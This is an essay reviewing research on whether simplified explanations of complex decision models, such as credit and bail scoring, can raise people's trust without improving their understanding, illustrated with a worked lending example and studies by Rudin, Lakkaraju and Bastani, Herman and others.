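# Whether simplified explanations of complex models can mislead while raising trust

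## What a simplified explanation is and how it can mislead

Research on explainable AI tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals and courts use models that score people, and both the people scored and the staff who act on the scores want reasons. American creditors must send anyone they turn down a notice with the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to a 1976 change in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty still stands, although the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025.

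The explanation the applicant receives is usually much simpler than the system behind the decision. A simplified explanation leaves out part of what the model does so that a person can understand it. Such explanations may make people more confident in a system without leaving them better informed about it.

### Why the model itself won't do

Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a small model is the model itself. For example, a person can read a six-line scoring sheet directly, without a separate explanation. Researchers call such models interpretable.

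People can't read a complex model, or black box, directly. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term "black box" both for a model too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one whose owner keeps it secret. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict test of whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Modern models, which can have millions of interlocking variables, plainly fail this test. Lipton adds that a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree fails too. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists trade secrets, the privacy of other people in the data, and the fear that applicants will game a system they understand as reasons for keeping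 a model secret.

Rudin proposes that we stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. When a simple model like that can replace the black box, nobody needs a simplified explanation. The rest of the field works on models that their owners can't or won't replace.

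### The explanations people meet

Imagine a lender whose model handles 1,000 loan applications. It rejects everyone with an income under 30,000, as well as 50 applicants who earn more than that but live in one district. It approves everyone else. Real models are far messier, but a simple one makes the gap between model and explanation easier to see. The applicants don't see the model's rules.

The lender could publish a surrogate model, a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate the complex one and shows in its place. The analyst runs many cases through the complex model, records its outputs, and trains a short rule list or a small decision tree to reproduce them. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) does this with decision trees, then compares the tree with the original model on cases not used in the fitting. For the lender, the obvious surrogate is a single rule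 that approves applicants whose income is at least 30,000.

Feature importance is a different format. It scores how much each input factor counted, usually for one decision at a time. LIME, the method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works by disturbing the input:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text.
2. Run each copy through the complex model and record the output.
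3. Give more weight to the copies that resemble the original.
4. Fit a small linear model (a weighted sum of a few factors) to those outputs, and show its weights.

In their illustration, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. These weights describe the model's behaviour around that one patient, so a factor that matters for one patient may matter little for the next.

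SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, gives each factor a score, and the scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output. To calculate a factor's score, SHAP takes the change in the expected output when that factor becomes known and averages it over every order in which the factors could become known.

The lender's model is small enough to work out the scores by hand. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants earn under 30,000. The model then approves 650, so its average output is 0.65. Suppose also that a rejected applicant from the district earns 40,000, and that income is treated only as above or below 30,000. The approval rate is 650 in 700, or about 0.93, among people above 30,000 and zero among people in the district. Averaging over the two possible orders gives income a score of +0.14 and the district a score of −0.79. Adding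 these to the average gives 0.65 + 0.14 − 0.79 = 0, which means rejection. The average and the scores always add up to the model's output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the analyst must first decide what the output would be when only some factors are known, and that this choice has its own consequences.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Everything else about the applicant stays fixed, and ideally the change is as small as possible. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, so somebody has to choose which one to send to the applicant.

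### Fidelity and faithfulness

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity: the share of cases, from some stated set, in which it gives the same output as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write it as one minus the expected disagreement. With *f* for the model, *g* for the explanation and *p* for the distribution of cases,

fidelity(*g*, *f*) = 1 − 𝔼[ ℓ(*g*(*x*), *f*(*x*)) ], with *x* drawn from *p*,

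where ℓ is 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they match. The lender's income rule disagrees with the model on 50 applicants in 1,000. The expected disagreement is 0.05 and the fidelity is 95%.

The rule is right about 950 people and wrong about all of the other 50, so its errors are concentrated in one small group. A lender who tested it only on applicants from other districts would report 100%. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explains that the overall error is an average of the errors in each region, weighted by how many test cases fall there, so a small region can have large errors without raising the average much. In one of Burger's experiments, 50 simple surrogates each imitated a neural network around a chosen point. The mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the point, so the fit was about twice as bad near the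 point each surrogate was meant to explain.

Faithfulness is stricter than fidelity because a faithful explanation must give the reasons the model actually used. Many papers treat the two words as synonyms, but high fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two factors always have equal values in the data. The model uses only the second factor, and the explanation uses only the first. They agree on every case, so fidelity is perfect, but the explanation is wrong about which factor the model uses.

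They then built a bail model that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that replaced both with prior jail terms and missed court dates. The explanation still matched the model on 98.2% of test cases. Of the law students who saw this explanation, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself. Only 41 students took part, across four groups, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

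An unfaithful surrogate can also make a model appear to use a factor that it doesn't use. Rudin criticises the news organisation ProPublica for this error. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found race among its factors, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race even if the original model does not.

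Faithfulness is hard to test. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judges can only measure plausibility, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. One automatic test keeps only the factors named in the explanation and checks whether the model's output stays about the same, while another removes those factors and checks whether the output changes sharply. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

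### What happens in the reader

Fidelity and faithfulness are properties of an explanation. Its effects on people need separate terms, because one effect occurs without the others more often than readers might expect.

Trust is an attitude, a person's stated confidence in a model, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's advice, and overreliance is following that advice when it is wrong. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes one measure of reliance, which is how far someone moves a first guess at, say, a house price towards the AI's suggestion. A clerk may have to rely on a system despite distrusting it, a possibility that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) raises. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found that questionnaire answers and behaviour diverged in several studies, and that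 most researchers use questionnaires. A finding that explanations "raise trust" is therefore usually based on what people say.

Understanding can be divided in the same way. Comprehension is what people can show they know when tested, and perceived understanding is how well they say they understand. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, measured both using a loan model and six explanation displays, including LIME and SHAP charts. Participants answered test questions such as whether the model would approve a given applicant and which factor had the most predictive power. They also rated, among other things, how well they thought they understood how the model makes decisions. Across 438 participants, the two scores correlated at 0.33, so either one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

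In an experiment with 200 people, reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that participants' ratings of how well they were doing tracked their ability to predict the model's decisions only when the explanations were entirely correct. People given flawed explanations therefore could not rely on their own sense of confusion to tell when they were predicting poorly.

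### Three ways to mislead

A simplified explanation misleads most plainly when it is false for some cases. The lender's income rule is false for 50 people, and an applicant from the district who earns 40,000 and reads it will wrongly expect a loan. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that an explanation much simpler than its model must differ from it on some input. The lender example shows that such errors can fall on one group of people while the explanation's overall agreement with the model stays high.

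A true explanation can also mislead when people read too much into it. Suppose the lender correctly tells an applicant from outside the district, who earns 28,000, that she would have got the loan with an income of 30,000. If she concludes that the model considers only income, or passes the advice to a friend inside the district, she has gone beyond the explanation's scope, meaning the questions it can properly answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of such out-of-scope readings in a credit setting, asked participants whether a given factor was the most important for *all* applicants, which nobody can work out from the explanation of a single case.

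Shanklin and colleagues give a subtler example. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Both did raise the score. But an applicant who uses the notice to decide what to fix, or which entries to check for errors, will overlook the credit-use figure, even though correcting it alone would remove 4 points. Part of the trouble is that a list of factors is ambiguous. It could mean that the decision depended on them, that they would have been enough by themselves, or only that they scored highest, and readers choose their own interpretation.

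Finally, an explanation can be true and reassuring but irrelevant. The lender might write that its model weighed every item on the form and that the bank reviews the model each year. Neither fact bears on why this application failed. Researchers call such explanations placebic because they have the form of a reason but don't explain the decision. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which compares placebic explanations with ones people can act on, participants rated statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations". An applicant could sincerely agree with that statement after reading the bank's letter. Rudin gives the example of a heat map showing which parts of a photo an image classifier used to label the animal a Siberian husky. The heat map for the label "transverse flute" looks nearly the same. A user who sees only the husky map may well feel reassured, though it gives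 no reason to prefer one label to the other.

A simplified explanation can mislead without anyone intending to deceive. Lipton warns that people may, "deliberately or not", tune a system to produce plausible but misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani did it deliberately, to show that it was possible. But an honest analyst who asked for the single-condition rule with the highest fidelity would get the lender's income rule, which leaves out the district, without anyone having decided to hide it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly innocent case, in which engineers who believe they are being transparent give managers a ranked list of influential factors, and the managers want to read it as a list of causes. There is a separate ethical dispute about whether simplifying an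 explanation to win trust is deceptive even when every sentence in it is true.

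## How surveys of interpretability separate explanation from comprehension

To tell whether a simplified explanation has misled someone, a researcher needs to know both what the explanation contained and what the reader took from it. Most surveys of interpretability research distinguish the two, but they draw the line in different places, and a word that one survey uses for the content of an explanation often refers to the reader's understanding in another.

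### Interpretability and completeness

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. An explanation is interpretable if its user can follow it, so it has to be simple enough for that person and use words that mean something to them. Interpretability therefore depends on the user, and a chart that a credit analyst reads easily may be useless to an applicant. Completeness is how accurately the explanation describes the system. One explanation is more complete than another if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

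The owner of a neural network could always explain it completely by publishing every parameter and operation, but that explanation would be too large for people to follow. Gilpin and colleagues mention ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which carries out about 10 billion operations to label a single picture. The descriptions that people find easiest to follow often have little predictive power.

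The imaginary lender, whose model approves 65% of applicants and rejects the rest on income or district, illustrates the trade-off. Someone who knows only that the lender usually approves applicants, and so always predicts approval, will be right about 65% of them. Adding the income threshold to the explanation raises this to 95%, and adding the district raises it to 100%. Each condition makes the explanation longer and more complete. Two conditions fully explain the lender's model, but a real model may need thousands.

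Gilpin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a method along this whole curve, from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. Two methods might tie when their explanations are limited to one factor but differ greatly when five are allowed, so comparing them only at one factor could miss the difference. With LIME, an analyst can plot the curve by adding factors to the weighted sum and recording how well it matches the model each time. Gilpin and colleagues also want systems to offer more detailed descriptions, even if fewer people can follow them.

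Part of their reason is a warning from another researcher, Herman, that people who grade explanations tend to favour simpler ones, so a researcher who relies on those grades may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. The same worry underlies their ethical objection to simplifying explanations to win trust.

Interpretability and completeness are both close to comprehension, but neither measures it. Interpretability concerns whether a given kind of user could follow the explanation. Completeness assumes an ideal reader, since ResNet's parameters let someone anticipate its behaviour in every situation only if that person can do ten billion calculations. Neither measure shows whether an actual applicant who has read the notice can say what the model would do, which can only be learned from the applicant.

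### Where other surveys draw the line

Lipton found that papers routinely called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the word had several meanings. Some papers used it to mean transparency, or knowing how the model works. One strict version of transparency requires that a person be able to work through every calculation. A second requires that each input, parameter and calculation make intuitive sense on its own. This is hard to achieve because, for instance, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. A third version concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably settles on a single solution.

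Other papers meant post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact that need not reveal how the model works. Lipton describes a game-playing system whose developers trained a second model to supply commentary by reproducing what human players said about their own strategy. The commentary could therefore sound right whatever the first model was doing. Lipton doesn't dismiss such accounts, and points out that people's explanations of their own decisions may be of the same kind. But anyone who offers one should state its purpose and show evidence that it achieves that purpose. One possible purpose is reader comprehension, which authors can avoid testing if they never state it as an aim.

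*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats explanation and interpretation as two mental representations that people form in parallel. An explanation is a detailed account of the mechanism behind an output. An interpretation is the gist of what the output means for the person's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

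Broniatowski concludes that explanation and interpretation are separate requirements for designers, because the mechanic needs the explanation and the driver may need only the interpretation. An applicant from the lender's district could correctly understand that the model applied its district condition and still not realize that earning more won't help. He also says that an interpretable system should give no more detail than a person needs for a consequential decision. On this view, a good interpretation leaves out detail, which Gilpin and colleagues count as a loss of completeness.

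Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed the literature for the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. They accept that explanations aim partly to persuade, but write that persuasion comes only from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. This is a sensible aim, but Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment showed that it is too hopeful as a description of what happens. More practically, Mueller and colleagues draw attention to the user's mental model, meaning the person's working idea of how the system behaves. They recommend studying it by having people predict the AI's decisions and interviewing them afterwards.

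To clarify terminology, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define comprehensibility as the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in a form humans can understand. They note that researchers usually assess it through the model's complexity, so a small decision tree can count as comprehensible before anyone has looked at it. Yet they also call understandability "two-sided", since it depends on the human as well as the model. Their definition of explainability includes the audience, so calling a system explainable requires saying to whom. They admit that it is hard to gauge objectively whether that audience has understood.

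### The same words for different things

Under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, a vendor could truthfully call a model comprehensible even if no customer had ever understood it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, uses "comprehension" to mean what people understand about a model. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a system must also be interactive to count as comprehensible. Paterakis and colleagues note that other authors treat comprehensibility and interpretability as the same thing.

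The meaning of "completeness" also varies. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) splits what Gilpin and colleagues call completeness into correctness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). The split is useful because a true counterfactual about one applicant's income is correct but leaves out most of the model. But people answering a questionnaire in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) report their impression of whether an explanation "seems complete". An applicant who read the lender's one-line income rule might well agree that it does, since the rule gives no sign that district is missing.

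| Word | Property of the model or explanation | Something in the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, interpretation | Gilpin and colleagues: a description of the system that its user can follow | Broniatowski: the gist a person draws from an output |
| Explanation | Nauta and colleagues: a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in human terms | Broniatowski: a detailed mental representation of the mechanism |
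| Comprehensibility, comprehension | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: an algorithm's ability to represent what it learned in human terms | Rong and colleagues: what a user actually grasps about the model |
| Completeness | Gilpin and colleagues: how many situations the explanation lets people anticipate | *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*: whether the explanation seems complete |

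Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, and group three of them under the user: its relevance to the user's needs, its fit with what the user already believes, and how far the user can control it. None of the twelve is whether the user understood the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles with user studies, reports that researchers still use the main terms interchangeably. It divides measures more clearly, separating those of the explanation itself from those of its effects on people, which would include comprehension.

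### Testing what people know

Measuring comprehension, as opposed to perceived understanding, requires a task that people can get wrong. Rong and colleagues describe several, and each is easy to imagine for the lender:

- **Forward simulation:** given a new applicant, predict whether the model will approve the loan.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** change the applicant's details so that the model gives a different answer.
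- **Feature queries:** say which factors the model uses.
- **Marginal effects queries:** say whether raising one factor, such as income, makes approval more likely.
- **Failure prediction:** say in which cases the model will be wrong.

These tasks can give very different results for the same person. Suppose an applicant believes that only income matters. On forward simulation with randomly chosen cases, she will score 95%, because the income rule matches the model's decisions in 95% of cases. If the researcher draws all the cases from the 50 rejected applicants in the district, she will score zero. A feature query about whether the model uses the district would reveal her mistake. So would a counterfactual task about one of those 50 people, because she will keep raising the income and the model will keep rejecting the application. To find out whether a simplification misled people, a researcher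 has to include questions about what it left out.

Rong and colleagues, crediting Lipton, note that forward simulation is a reasonable measure only for models simple enough to hold in mind, and that researchers need narrower questions for larger ones. Failure prediction has the drawback of testing knowledge of the world as well as knowledge of the model. Even someone who knows the lender's two conditions can't tell whether the model was wrong to reject an applicant without some idea of whether she would have repaid.

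Some studies test whether people understand the explanation, which Rong and colleagues distinguish from understanding the model. This is worth testing because people can't learn from a chart they can't read. But if a SHAP chart is unfaithful to the model, a person can read it correctly and still be wrong about the model.

Rating scales are much easier to administer. In the questionnaire from *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, respondents rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works". Other statements cover whether the explanation is satisfying or has enough detail. Such items can be poorly worded. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) collects examples, including "I trust the system as it provides interpretations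 of the results". That statement combines trust with a reason for it, so a clinician who trusts the system for other reasons has no clear way to answer.

### When the measure picks the wrong explanation

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and a decision task. They call the prediction task a proxy task because predicting an AI's answer is an artificial substitute for what people would use the AI to do.

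Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. Its explanations either showed four photographs of plates it considered similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, for example when it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

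In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
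| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People in the decision task trusted the ingredient lists more than the photographs, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when using the lists. A designer who relied on those trust ratings would have chosen the lists anyway. Ratings of how well people understood the recommendations didn't differ significantly between the two versions, and the prediction scores were tied, so neither measure would have helped the designer choose. Trust ratings from the prediction task did favour the photographs, but that looks like luck, since the preference reversed in the decision task.

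Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reason is effort. Predicting an AI's answer from its explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. People in the decision task may have done this to avoid working through the ingredient lists, which participants in the prediction task had found slightly more demanding. They may even have taken the harder explanation as a sign of a more competent AI. The experiments didn't test this account directly, but a small follow-up is consistent with it. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction task had. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them pay attention, which would mean that thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people read explanations, also changes how they read them.

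The differences in trust are small, at most a quarter of a point, and the result about the AI's mistakes comes from 65 online workers judging plates of food, though Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. A stronger objection is that their prediction task may have been a weak test of comprehension. Participants knew the true answer, so anyone who always guessed that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, well above the average of 64%. A better test might have shown a difference between the two explanations. Still, the study shows that a designer can't assume that a prediction score or a rating will identify the explanation that helps people spot errors.

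### How often anyone tests comprehension

In their loan study, Kaufman and colleagues cite a figure of 22% for the share of explainability tools that researchers have evaluated with people. That figure most likely comes from Nauta and colleagues, who examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 1 in 5 papers included a user study, while 1 in 3 offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable.

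The figure covers papers that propose methods, not tools that banks or hospitals use. None of the twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Any user study counts, even one that only asks whether people liked the explanation, so the share of papers that tested comprehension must be smaller.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a far lower figure. From 18,254 papers on explainable AI, they read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" and found that only 128, or 0.7% of the total, included some kind of human study. But their search terms didn't include "user study", a very common name for such an experiment, so the search probably missed many. They allow for a tenfold error, which would still give only 7%. Since Nauta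 and colleagues reviewed every paper in their sample, 1 in 5 is the better estimate for new methods at major conferences, and 0.7% is best read as a lower bound for the wider literature.

Suh and colleagues report that many of the 128 studies asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Others asked participants to choose between the new method and an obviously worse one, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Thirteen studies didn't report how many people took part.

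Some researchers defend testing explanations without people. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that user studies favour explanations that match what people already expect, which puts methods that reflect the model more closely at a disadvantage. This is a good reason not to let users judge faithfulness, but researchers still can't measure comprehension without testing people.

Only a minority of the papers that involve people test comprehension. Rong and colleagues list what each of the 97 papers they reviewed measured. By a count of that list, 25 tested understanding of the model with a task and 22 used ratings, with 9 doing both. If a fifth of new methods get a user study and about a quarter of user studies test comprehension, roughly one new method in twenty has had such a test. This estimate is rough because the two samples differ, and it may be too high because Rong and colleagues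 drew partly on human-computer interaction conferences.

The overlap with trust is even smaller, since only 3 of the 31 papers on the list that measured trust also tested comprehension. The other 28 could not have detected trust rising while comprehension stayed the same. Later work hasn't clearly closed this gap. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), another survey of user studies, found that researchers examined understanding more often than any other goal, but that most still measured trust by asking people. The main findings of *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (November 2026) were gains in perceived understanding and perceived trust.

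## The view that simplifying to win trust is deceptive

Some researchers think an explanation that raises trust without leaving people better informed is morally wrong as well as unhelpful. Gilpin and colleagues, who put this most strongly, call it "fundamentally unethical" to win people's trust with a simplified account of a complex system when those people can't understand where the account falls short. They think it is even worse if someone has optimised the explanation to hide the system's faults, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did with their bail model.

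### What the charge covers

Whether Gilpin and colleagues consider a simplified explanation deceptive depends on why someone simplified it and on what readers can understand. They accept some simplification, and in the same survey they list gaining trust among the things explainable models should do.

The purpose of a simplification makes little difference to the reader. Suppose the imaginary lender publishes only its income rule, which leaves out the 50 applicants whom the model rejects because of their district. An applicant from that district is equally misinformed whether the lender wanted to reassure her or just ran out of space on the form. But the purpose affects what the lender does on learning of the problem. A lender that wanted to inform people has a reason to add the district, while one that wanted their trust has a reason to leave it out, because they would probably object to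 it. Purpose also decides whether "deceptive" is the right word, since deceiving people usually takes intent, but even an honest analyst can mislead them. Gilpin and colleagues call these explanations "inherently misleading".

The condition about limitations is hard to meet. The lender could print a note that the rule matches the model in 95% of cases, but an applicant who is an exception would not learn from it that she is one. To tell her, the lender would have to mention the district, which would disclose the whole model. When a real model has thousands of conditions, no short note can tell every reader where the simplification fails. Read strictly, the charge of deception therefore covers many explanations that well-meaning companies might send out to reassure customers. It does not cover simplifications whose limits people understand, so even someone who thinks that every good explanation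 simplifies could accept it.

Gilpin and colleagues write that users may "justifiably" reach dangerous or unfounded conclusions. An applicant in the district who earns 28,000 might read the income rule, take a second job to reach 32,000 and be rejected again. She would have reasoned correctly from what the lender told her, so reading more carefully wouldn't have helped. Knowing that a bank's one-line summary is incomplete, as most people do, would not have told her that the extra income was useless, so it is a weak reason to doubt that she was justified.

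### Choosing explanations by their ratings

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) describes how a whole field could end up producing persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it has the highest fidelity possible in its format, such as the best-matching decision tree with fewer than ten levels. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations.

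Gilpin and colleagues summarise Herman's argument as a warning that human judges favour simpler descriptions. Limiting complexity is one of Herman's examples of persuasion, but the argument is broader. People understand a model better and trust it more when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, people may rate an explanation more highly because it repeats their mistake, even when it is less faithful or more complicated. Suppose the lender's applicants believe that banks look at income and savings. They might rate a rule that mentions both above the income rule, although it is longer and the model ignores savings.

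Publication then amplifies the effect, because journals and conferences tend to publish the methods that score best and other researchers copy them. Each round therefore favours whatever feature pleased the raters, and researchers may never identify it.

Herman offers an argument but no experiment. The meal study by Buçinca and colleagues is consistent with the argument, since people trusted the ingredient lists more but caught fewer mistakes with them. Still, one comparison can't show that a whole field has drifted. Replacing human judges with automatic scores may not solve the problem. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and checked whether six quality scores reflected the damage. The damaged versions scored better than the intact ones on measures that reward an explanation for concentrating on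 a few factors.

Herman suggests two remedies. Researchers could first fit the most faithful explanation and only then cut it down, for example from a tree of 40 levels to one of 10, which would let them measure what the simplification cost. Or they could write the users' expectations into the formula that they use to fit the explanation, by adding the term

*C* · Σ (*y*<sub>user</sub>(*x*) − *y*<sub>expl</sub>(*x*))²,

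where *y*<sub>user</sub> is the output that users expect for a case, *y*<sub>expl</sub> is the output that the explanation predicts, and *C*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation.

Suppose the lender's applicants expect approval for everyone above 30,000. An analyst scores each explanation by counting the cases where it differs from the model and adding *C* times the number of cases where it differs from what users expect. A lower score is better. The income rule differs from the model on 50 applicants and from users' expectations on none, so it scores 50. The full rule, which includes the district, differs from the model on none and from users' expectations on 50, so it scores 50*C*. The full rule is therefore better for any *C* below 1, though someone who chose by agreement with users alone would pick the income rule. The drawback, as Herman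 admits, is that finding out what users expect is expensive and the answer differs from person to person.

### Rudin's case for doing without explanations

Gilpin and colleagues would let a company keep its black box if it also offered fuller descriptions. Rudin draws a stronger conclusion:

1. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
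2. Any other explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs.
3. If explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and people can't tell whether theirs is the one.
4. They therefore can't trust the explanation, and so they can't trust the black box.
5. For high-stakes decisions, organisations should use an interpretable model instead, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

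Researchers have since proved formal versions of the premise in steps 1 and 2. The premise concerns explanations that stand in for the whole model, whereas a counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan with an income of 30,000" can be completely true without reproducing the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on different grounds, because the smallest change that would alter the decision may not be the same for everyone.

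Step 4 is the weakest. A lender could earn trust in a black box without explaining anything, by showing that it had predicted defaults well for ten years. Explanations that are sometimes wrong can also be useful, as one of Rudin's own examples suggests. A neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. But an engineer who sees a suspicious explanation can run more cases through the model, which an applicant with a single letter can't do. The step is therefore more convincing for people affected by a decision than for those who build the system.

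Some of Rudin's other arguments don't depend on the claim that simplifying to win trust is deceptive. The COMPAS risk score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Complexity also leads to clerical errors, which explaining the model doesn't prevent because staff still have to enter every factor. If they have a 1% chance of getting each of 130 factors wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three factors.

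Rudin also wants researchers to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. The reason, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a work in the philosophy of science, is that a surrogate describes one way the black box might work, which may not be how it actually works.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, under which anyone deploying a black box must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. It predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. The burden would be heavy because it is generally hard to prove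 whether the accurate models for a problem include an interpretable one, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) points out. The reporting rule looks more workable, since it only requires a comparison.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

All this assumes that giving up the black box doesn't lead to many more wrong decisions. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and past debts. One test came from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to predict loan defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report how different models do on those data:

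| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees (black box) | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network (black box) | 72.2% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |
| Decision tree with seven leaves (interpretable) | about 72% |

The first three figures varied by about two points between test sets, so these are effectively ties.

Rudin and colleagues explain such ties by the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where many different models perform about equally well. Whether someone defaults depends partly on illness, job loss and other events that aren't in the data and that no model can predict, so many models come about equally close to the best possible result. If every complex model has a simple one within some small distance δ, measured by how much their outputs differ, then a ball of radius δ around a good complex model contains a simple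 model. If the set of good models has room for four such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models. The argument depends on enough noise to make the set large, and on simple models that can approximate complex ones.

Equally accurate models can reach their answers differently. Scrambling an outside estimate of credit risk increased the boosted trees' error measure by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%. An interpretable model that is as accurate as a black box can therefore replace it but can't explain the black box's past decisions.

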